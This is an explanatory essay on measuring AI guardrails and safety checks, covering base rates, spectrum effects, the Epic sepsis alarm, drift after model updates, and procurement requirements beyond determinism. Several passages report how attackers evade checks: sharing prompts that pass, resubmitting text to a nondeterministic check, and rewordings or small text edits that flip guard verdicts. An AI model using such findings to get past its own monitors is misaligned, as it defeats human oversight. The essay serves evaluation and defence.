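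They then tested several detectors themselves. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a random attack had an 87.9% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless session. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be right. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, an LLM judge released by Meta, running on Llama 3.3 70B. When they repeated 500 of its calls, its verdict was the same 97% of the time. At a 2% attack rate, though, only 7% to 10% of its alerts would be correct, depending on the benchmark.

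### Easy cases and borderline ones

The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but both depend on how difficult the cases are. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. A test that accurately distinguishes advanced cancer from perfect health may be less accurate at distinguishing early cancer from a harmless cyst.

Here is an invented example for a safety check:

| Harmful requests | Sensitivity | Share of test set | Share of live requests |
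|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 98% | 90% | 40% |
| Borderline | 50% | 10% | 60% |

The check catches 93.2% of harmful requests in the test but only 69.2% in live use, even though its verdict on any particular request is the same in both.

Harmless requests vary in difficulty too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scored each guard as the percentage of harmful requests it blocked minus the percentage of harmless requests it blocked. With ordinary harmless requests, one guard scored 87 points and another scored 80. With deliberately difficult harmless requests, the first scored only 22 and the second 71. A buyer whose harmless test requests were all ordinary would have picked the first guard, but by these figures the second is the better choice once more than one in eight harmless requests is difficult.

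The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 falsely flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of its flags would be correct if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were the hard kind. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) similarly found that a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

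A test may lack borderline cases because its developers removed them. Li, Tang and colleagues note in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) that benchmark developers often exclude items on which human raters disagree too much. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes many of the cases a check is most likely to get wrong.

A tester can find a spectrum effect by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for easy and borderline items. People should grade the difficulty before they see the check's verdicts, or they may call an item difficult just because the check got it wrong. An operator can then weight the results by how often easy and borderline items occur in its own product. The tester should also break the results down by topic, language and type of user, and report the number of cases in each group, because a sensitivity based on only ten cases is unreliable.

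### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released a sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with fixed coefficients. The same patient data would therefore always produce the same score.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers used a score of 6 or higher as the alarm threshold. They determined which patients had sepsis from official surveillance criteria, or from diagnostic codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ failure. Their published totals imply the following table:

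| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 12%. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis both triggered an alarm and had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team excluded scores after that point because an alarm is of little use once treatment has begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition differed from the clinically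 meaningful one. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much the model's performance fell because the patients were new.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test of the model's first version in two county emergency departments. Its sensitivity was 14.7% and its PPV 7.6% when only alarms within six hours of sepsis were counted. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the alarms gave no advance warning.

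In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, PPV was between 13% and 26%, about twice the first version's.

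The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version without local adjustment on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Clinicians couldn't see its scores, so the alarms had no effect on treatment. The results differed greatly by age:

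| Age | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |
| All patients | 3.3% | 62.0% | 87.6% | 14.5% |

If we calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) for each age group using that group's prevalence but the sensitivity and specificity for all patients, we get about 3% for the youngest group and 27% for the oldest. The true values were 22.9% and 13.7%. Adjusting only for prevalence works if sensitivity and specificity stay the same across groups, but not otherwise.

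Tuttle and colleagues also found that the result depended on what they counted. There were 6 false alarms for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, but 24 when they evaluated the predictions made throughout each stay. The false-alarm rate of a guardrail that checks every message also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. With a rate of 1% per message and independent errors, about 39% of harmless 50-message conversations would have at least one false alarm.

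### Unfamiliar data, languages and wordings

In recent tests, guard models (language models or classifiers trained to work as guardrails) lost very different amounts of accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the model that did best on public benchmarks scored 91.0% on those benchmarks but 33.8% on 145 newly written prompts. The model may have seen the public prompts in training, and the new prompts may also have been harder.

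Other losses are much smaller. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) measures its guard model by F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV. On one test set, the model scored 87.5% after training on data from the same source and 82.1% after training on a different dataset.

Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another. None separated attacks from harmless sessions in the second collection better than chance, although one had an AUROC of 0.999 on the first. The same type of detector scored 0.996 on the second collection when they trained it there. In both collections, attacks and harmless sessions contained different stock phrases, and the detector had probably learned those phrases instead of how a hijacked agent behaves.

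A guard can also do well in English and poorly in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes this to decision boundaries that have never been exercised in those languages, and reports misses and false alarms separately for each language. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that guard models scored highest in English, and calls English-centred results a "deceptive ceiling".

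English isn't always the safest language, however. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested chatbots' own refusals rather than separate guards. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. An operator therefore has to test each language instead of applying a standard correction to the English result.

Even a small change of wording can change a safety rating. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, asked a language model to reword chatbot answers without changing their meaning, then scored every version with six guard models. Fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard had confidently rated safe had a rewording that it rated unsafe. But between 36% and 75% of the answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe had a rewording that it rated safe. The model that wrote the rewordings was small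 and also checked them, so some may have changed the meaning.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be more consistent. When they used the average score of all rewordings as the target, verdicts changed less often but accuracy fell, apparently because the guards moved towards calling everything safe. A more cautious target also made verdicts more consistent, but raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average.

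### When the world changes and the check does not

A check can become less accurate even if nobody alters it. Suppose a bank bans its chatbot from discussing cryptocurrency, then starts selling cryptocurrency accounts a year later. A rule that blocks the topic was right at first and is now wrong, even though it still gives the same verdict on the same text. Slang and coded insults change too. Li and colleagues point out that a fixed test set can't keep up with the changing forms of hate speech, and that developers have no established norms for when to revise a test set or stop using it.

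The coronavirus pandemic changed the mix of patients on whom the first Epic model was used. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alarm each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of daily alarms rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alarms off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alarms may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

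In AI products, the change may come from a new version of the model that the check supervises. If the new model writes long plans or code where the old one wrote short replies, a check developed on short replies will be applied to text unlike anything in its test.

Some checks read the model's internal states instead of its text, so updating the model can affect them more directly. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold of such checks to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the underlying model without changing the check or its threshold. In one update of Mistral 7B, a small open model, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. In another, sensitivity fell from 74% to 37%.

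AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in both cases, so the checks still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. But the scores had shifted, which left the old threshold in the wrong place. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Where Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to about 1% without any new labels.

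Repeating an old test won't necessarily reveal a problem. If a frozen, deterministic check reads only the text, it will give the same verdicts in December on messages saved in January, even if it does badly on December's messages. To find out how well it does on those, the operator has to label some of them.

### People who look for what gets through

A check's average accuracy is a fairly good measure of the protection it gives when nobody is trying to get past it. The patients in the Medicaid study, for example, had no reason to hide their symptoms. But people who want a harmful answer may try different requests and keep using the ones that work. The harmful requests that reach the check then include more of the ones it misses than a random sample would.

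Suppose a check misses 1% of the harmful requests in a test, then receives 1,000 harmful requests in its first week of use and lets about 10 through. Someone finds a request that passes and shares it, and 300 of the next week's 1,000 requests are copies. The check misses all 300 and about 7 of the other 700, so its miss rate rises to about 31%, although it would still be 1% on the original test set.

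Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed tested attackers who adapt to the detector. In their own experiment, one detector caught 77% of attacks, but only 3% after a simple change to text that attackers control. They did not test whether the altered attacks still worked.

### Monitoring what the check lets through

An operator can watch for some changes with little effort. A sudden rise or fall in the share of items flagged is a reason to investigate, as it was in the hospitals. Shire and Kim also estimated the new false-alarm rate by rescoring stored harmless prompts after an update. This detected about 92% of the damaging changes and gave a false warning for about 10% of the others.

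In *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, Lipskiy and Flowerday (2026) warn that one hospital may see only part of a failure that affects many hospitals. A vendor can look for such failures by comparing results across its customers.

These methods don't show how many harmful items the check misses. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 0.1%, the alert log contains 80 harmful items and 19,980 harmless ones. Reviewers can calculate PPV from the log, but the 20 misses are among the 79,940 items that the check passed. If the log contained only 40 harmful items the following week, there could have been fewer harmful items to catch, or the check could have missed more of them, and the log alone wouldn't show which.

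Reviewers therefore also need to read some of the passed items, preferably mixed with flagged ones and without seeing the verdicts. A modest sample is enough when harm is common. At a prevalence of 8.25%, about 2.2% of the items that the same check passes would be harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 passed items would contain about 22 misses.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about one passed item in 4,000 is harmful. If reviewers read 3,000 passed items at random and found no harm, the rate of harmful items could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three, or about 80 misses among all the passed items. Since the check caught 80 harmful items, its sensitivity could be as low as 50%.

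Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on suspicious items, such as those that drew user complaints, scored just below the threshold or were flagged by a different kind of check. Suppose a second check flags 500 of the 79,940 items that the first check passed, and reviewers find that 12 of those 500 are harmful. The first check caught 80 harmful items and missed at least 12, so its sensitivity on that batch was at most 87%.

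The operator still needs a random sample of the remaining 79,440 items, because both checks may have missed the same ones. If reviewers read 2,000 of these, each harmful item they find represents about 40 among the 79,440. Most samples would contain none, so the operator would have to combine results from many weeks to get a useful estimate, and a change in the check's accuracy during that time could go unnoticed.

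## How determinism claims mislead buyers, and what to ask for instead

Even an operator who runs a check every day has trouble counting its misses, and a buyer has to choose a check before running it. Many vendors cite determinism as a reason to buy theirs. But a check can return the same result for the same input every time and still miss most of the harm.

### What vendors promise

*The Authoritative Guide to Deterministic AI and Guardrails for Auditable Workflows* defines deterministic AI as AI that follows explicit rules, so that "the same inputs produce the same outputs". Jaysingh, who wrote the guide, is chief executive of Zingtree, which sells software for customer-service teams. The guide recommends a deterministic layer to any company that may have to defend its AI's decisions in an audit.

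Further down, the guide compares deterministic and probabilistic systems. It lists the typical failure of a deterministic system as "Wrong rule, consistently" and the risk of misusing one as "Locks in bad policy". These phrases describe systematic error well, but the summary at the top of the guide leaves it out.

The guide's main evidence comes from 1st Central, a British insurer. In the six weeks after it adopted Zingtree's software, its staff made about a third as many errors as before. But they had previously worked from PDFs and old software, so the improvement may have come simply from replacing PDFs with step-by-step guidance, and we can't tell how much determinism contributed.

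Salesforce (2025), which sells business software and AI agents, tells companies that hoping an AI will behave correctly isn't enough: "You need to know it will, every single time." It recommends letting language models interpret requests and having "deterministic logic" carry out the critical actions. That is a sensible design for payments, but Salesforce gives figures only for adoption and business results, such as more than 18,500 customer organisations, and no error rate.

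Maven AGI, which sells customer-service agents, warns in *What "Deterministic Control" Actually Means for AI Agents* (2026) that "deterministic control" could go the way of terms like "guardrails", which "became marketing shorthand before anyone agreed on what they actually described". The company uses the term to mean that the platform fixes, before the agent starts, which data the agent can retrieve, which actions it can take and when it must hand over to a person.

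This definition is clear, but it matches only one of the four promises that "deterministic" can cover, that a model cannot override a block. Maven AGI concludes that the resulting agent behaves consistently. That doesn't follow, because the agent still reasons freely within its permissions. Two customers with the same right to a refund could get different answers from an agent that never exceeds those permissions.

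### From "same verdict" to "safe"

The sales argument has three steps, and repeatability supports only the first:

| Step | Does repeatability support it? |
|---|---|
| The check gives the same verdict on the same request, so it is predictable | Yes, for requests somebody has already tried |
| It is predictable, so it complies with the policy | **No. The evidence is missing here** |
| It complies with the policy, so it is safe | No. This depends on what the policy covers |

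A safety check can be deterministic and still be hard to predict. Someone who can read a rule engine's rules can often work out what it will do with a new request, but nobody can do this dependably for a language model, even one that always gives the same answer to the same request.

Jaysingh's guide contains a good example for the second step. One of its sample rules sends a refund request to a manager if the purchase cost more than 500 and the customer made it within the last 30 days. On its own, this rule wouldn't send a manager a refund request for a purchase of 600 on day 31, although a late request arguably needs more scrutiny. Another rule may deal with late refunds. But if company policy required a manager to see every large refund, this rule would break the policy in the same way every time. Someone would have to compare the rule's verdicts with the policy to find the problem, because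 rerunning the rule would only produce the same verdicts.

Suppose the company corrects the rule, and the check now follows the policy exactly. If the policy doesn't limit the number of refunds, a fraudster can still claim ten refunds of 499 without a manager seeing any of them. Testing the verdicts against the policy wouldn't reveal this problem either, because the fault is in the policy.

### Why buyers ask for determinism

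A vendor can demonstrate determinism in a few minutes by submitting the same request 50 times. The buyer doesn't need labelled data or expert knowledge to see that all 50 verdicts match.

Measuring the miss rate takes far more work. By the rule of three, showing that a check misses no more than about 1% of harmful requests requires testing it on about 300 of them and finding no misses. If 1% of requests are harmful, someone has to read about 30,000 requests to find those 300. At half a minute each, this would take one expert 250 hours.

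Researchers are also tempted to measure whatever is easy. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that automated scoring can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". Sales meetings probably similarly favour properties that a vendor can demonstrate on the spot.

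Many buyers also lack the knowledge to ask for more. In May 2026, WiredGov published a report on a workshop held by techUK, a British trade association. The report found that buyers rarely request model cards (documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and limits), mainly because most procurement staff don't yet know how to interpret them. It also found vendors' disclosures largely inadequate.

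Even advice that is sceptical of guardrails can point buyers towards consistency. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski suggest asking which risks the guardrails don't cover, how consistent they are, what evidence shows that they work reliably, and what happens when they fail. These questions are useful, but a vendor could answer the ones about consistency and reliability with a repeatability test. A buyer could instead ask "What share of harmful requests do the guardrails miss, and how do you know?", which would be harder to evade. Burt and his co-authors work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI governance, so they have an interest in concluding that guardrails aren't enough.

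The claim that determinism misleads buyers rests on this reasoning about incentives and on the gap in the sales argument, not on a documented purchase that went wrong because a buyer mistook repeatability for accuracy. Some buyers surely understand the difference and want determinism for their auditors.

### Two bids compared

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 1% are harmful, and has bids for two safety checks. Check A is deterministic. Check B changes its verdict on 3% of requests when the company reruns it.

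| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | 100% | 97% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 95% |
| Specificity | 99% | 97% |
| Harmful requests missed | 4,000 | 500 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 29,700 |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 24% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.6% | 97.0% |

A looks better on every line except sensitivity and misses. A buyer who asked only about consistency and accuracy would choose A, which would let through eight times as many harmful requests.

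B is better only for buyers who lose enough from each miss. Each month it prevents 3,500 misses but raises 19,800 extra false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 5.7 times (19,800/3,500) as costly as a false alarm. If a needless review costs £2, the average miss would have to cost more than about £11. Missing a fraudulent payment could easily cost that much, but missing a rude joke might not.

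The break-even point also depends on how common harmful requests are. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, a miss would have to be about 57 times as bad as a false alarm for B to be the better choice. If 10% were harmful, B would be better even if a miss were only slightly more than half as bad as a false alarm.

The company also needs enough reviewers to handle the flags. B would flag 39,200 requests a month and A would flag 15,900. At two minutes per flag, the difference is about 780 hours of work a month, or nearly five full-time jobs. Without enough reviewers, the company may find that flags are dismissed unread, and much of B's advantage will disappear.

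B's inconsistency helps attackers who resubmit the same text. In the worst case, every harmful request has an independent 5% chance of getting past B on each attempt. After ten attempts, about 40% of harmful requests would have succeeded at least once, which is the share that always gets past A. With more attempts, B would do worse than A. The company could prevent this by storing B's verdicts and returning the stored verdict whenever someone resubmits the same text. B would then be repeatable for identical requests, with about the same error rates as before.

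Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a better argument for A. In this response to proposed US guidance on testing, AI researchers describe testing 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and finding that AI agents often get different results on the same task under identical conditions. They argue that two agents can be equally accurate even though one fails in fixed, identifiable ways and the other fails unpredictably, and that the first is easier to manage.

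Suppose 3,000 of A's 4,000 misses are in Portuguese. The company could send every Portuguese request to a person, and the check's misses would fall to 1,000. This could make A competitive with B, depending on how many Portuguese requests there are. Determinism means the check misses the same requests every time, but someone still has to label enough requests to notice that most of the misses are in Portuguese. The Princeton University researchers want evaluators to report consistency alongside accuracy, not in place of it.

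If the tender requires determinism, the company will reject B before anyone has compared the misses. The company could still prefer A, but it should know about A's 3,500 additional misses when it chooses.

### What a tender should require

Each requirement in a tender (the document that invites vendors to bid) should test a particular claim:

| Requirement | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| A written definition of the harm | "It detects harmful content" |
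| All four cells of the table of verdict against truth, on independently labelled cases | "It is accurate" |
| Results on the buyer's own requests | "It will work for you" |
| Confidence intervals | "We tested it thoroughly" |
| Results on reworded requests | "It understands meaning" |
| A new test after every update | "It will keep working" |
| Determinism, where an audit or a permission depends on it | "You can replay any decision" |

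The definition of harm should include borderline examples, with the buyer's ruling on each. A bank might write that the check should pass an explanation of what a bond is but not advice on which bond to buy. Without such examples, two bidders could test their checks against different ideas of harm, and the buyer couldn't compare their figures.

The table should contain counts as well as percentages, and the bidder should explain who labelled the cases and whether the labellers could see the check's verdicts. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) advises doctors to find out what reference standard a vendor used and to be wary of the word "validated" when no details come with it. It also warns against relying on a single headline figure, such as accuracy, that hides the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

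A check can do much worse on **the buyer's own requests** than on a vendor's test set. The buyer can save a few weeks of requests, remove personal details and run every bidder's check on the same set, which the bidders shouldn't see beforehand. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance*, for public bodies in the UK, suggests giving suppliers dummy data where possible. A buyer can use dummy data to test whether a check works with its software, but not to measure how many real harmful requests the check will miss.

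**Confidence intervals** stop a bidder from benefiting from a small test. A check that catches 38 of 40 harmful requests and one that catches 380 of 400 both have a measured sensitivity of 95%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99% for the first and about 92% to 97% for the second. If the tender requires the lower end to be above 90%, only the second check passes. In February 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, published statistical methods for calculating this uncertainty and named procurers among the intended readers.

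A test that uses **reworded requests** needs to include some whose meaning has changed, or a check that always answers "safe" will get a perfect score for consistency. A buyer could take 200 labelled requests and have someone write two versions of each, one that means the same and one with a small edit that makes a harmful request harmless or a harmless request harmful.

Updates can change a check's accuracy without the buyer noticing. The contract should require the vendor to announce each update in advance and rerun the labelled test, adding some recent cases because the requests the check handles also change over time. It should also let the buyer keep the old version for a while if the new one does worse. The check still needs monitoring between updates.

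A tender should require determinism if an auditor has to replay decisions or if the check controls what an agent may do. It should state exactly what the buyer needs the vendor to guarantee. For an audit, it could say that the same input, version and settings must always give the same verdict, and that the vendor must keep every version available for as long as the auditor may need it. If the vendor retires a model after a year, an auditor can't replay a decision from two years ago, even if the model was deterministic.

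For permissions, the buyer should require that every route to the payment system or other tool goes through the check, and should have someone try to find a way around it. The buyer can then reject bids that fail a necessary determinism requirement and rank the rest by the number of false alarms plus the number of misses, with each miss weighted by how serious it is compared with a false alarm.

### What laws and buyers' guides ask for

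The EU's AI Act treats accuracy and consistency as separate requirements. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Consistency here means maintaining the level of accuracy over time. A deterministic check whose accuracy fell from 95% to 70% as requests changed would arguably fail this requirement, even though it always gave the same verdict on the same text.

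Article 15 also requires providers to declare in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It doesn't set a minimum level or specify the metrics, so a provider might declare overall accuracy and leave out the miss rate. *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements.

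Buyers can't rely on Article 15 yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it will apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 if their use makes them high-risk, as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 if they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Many guardrails on ordinary chatbots will probably fall outside Article 15.

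The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats accuracy and consistency as separate requirements. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The code's safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the most capable models and requires developers' evaluations to have three properties. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. External validity means they are a good guide to behaviour outside it. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

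Reproducibility in this sense describes the evaluation, not the model or check being evaluated. A check with some randomness can have a reproducible sensitivity of 95%, because the average over thousands of requests barely changes between runs. The code also requires developers to test whether their safety measures work, including against people trying to defeat them, and to consider whether the measures will become less effective later. It binds only the developers who sign it, but a buyer could copy these requirements into a contract.

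NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST is now revising, uses an engineering standard's definition of reliability, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A check that gives the same wrong verdict every time is unreliable by this definition, but psychologists, who use the word to mean consistency, would call it perfectly reliable. A buyer who reads that a check is "99.9% reliable" should therefore ask what the vendor counted.

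The framework defines accuracy separately, as closeness to the true values. Under this framework, evaluators should consider false positive and false negative rates when measuring accuracy, and use realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. A buyer could cite this passage when asking for most of the table that compares the check's verdicts with the correct ones.

NIST has since drafted more detailed guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft that the Princeton researchers commented on, lists validity and reproducibility as separate goals and names procurement specialists among the people who use evaluation reports. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents another NIST draft, a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own needs.

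The government institutes' *Best Practice* also distinguishes consistency from correctness. It lists consistency as an advantage of automated scoring, but still tells evaluators to validate LLM judges against human judgments on a representative sample. It covers tests of what models can do and excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, so a buyer of guardrails would have to adapt it.

Medical buyers' guides mostly focus on accuracy. The NHS's *Does this product perform in line with the manufacturer's claims*, written for health organisations in England, advises buyers to weigh sensitivity against specificity according to the consequences of each error. It also advises them to consider the threshold, ask for tests on data the model hasn't seen, and compare the product with whatever it would replace. It doesn't tell them to check whether the product gives the same answer twice.

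The NHS guide recommends the area under the curve (the AUROC used earlier) as a helpful single measure because it doesn't depend on the threshold. This is also a weakness for a guardrail, because the operator will run the check at one threshold and the AUROC doesn't show how many harmful requests get through at that threshold.

### Small buyers and auditors

A small company that doesn't have the experts to label 30,000 requests can label far fewer if it only needs to choose between two checks. It needs labels only for the requests on which the checks disagree. When both checks flag a request or both pass it, they are both right or both wrong, so that request can't affect which of them has fewer misses or false alarms.

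A sample of 10,000 requests would contain about 100 harmful ones. Check A would flag about 159 requests and check B about 392, so they would disagree on at most 551. At a minute each, one expert could label those in about nine hours, without seeing which check had flagged which request. On average, the labels would show that B missed 35 fewer harmful requests and raised 198 more false alarms than A, which gives the same break-even point of about 5.7.

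This method shows which check is better for the company, but not how good either one is, since both may miss the same harmful requests. To estimate how good each check is, the company also needs a random sample of the requests that both passed.

Some buyers are too small to do even this. A shop whose chatbot receives 1,000 requests a month, 1% of them harmful, would need two and a half years to collect 300 harmful requests, so it has to rely on tests by others. The NHS's *Will this product work in practice* suggests asking a manufacturer how effective its product has been in other organisations, and a shop could ask a vendor for results from similar shops. Several shops could also pay for one test together, perhaps through a trade association. If there is still little evidence, the shop can limit the harm a missed request could do, for example by not letting the chatbot issue refunds.

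Governments are starting to take on some of the testing, but little of it helps these buyers yet. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme is starting with models that interpret images, so a shop can't yet look up a guardrail's miss rate there.

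Auditors also object because they need reproducible records, but a company can document a decision without being able to reproduce it. Jaysingh's guide recommends logging the inputs, data sources, version of the rules, rules that applied, model version, any human action and the times. A company can log nearly all of this even if the check has some randomness, and the log will show what the check decided and what happened next. Only rerunning the check to get the same decision requires determinism, so buyers should ask for determinism where a regulator expects to replay decisions.

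Neither the log nor the rerun shows whether the decision was right. Jaysingh proposes six measures of whether a system is ready for an audit, such as the share of cases with a complete log (at least 98%) and the share with a record of which rules applied (at least 99.5%). All six concern the completeness and order of the records, so a system that applied the wrong rule to every case could score 100% on all of them. An auditor could also measure how often independent reviewers, who haven't seen the system's verdicts, reach the same decisions on a random sample of cases.
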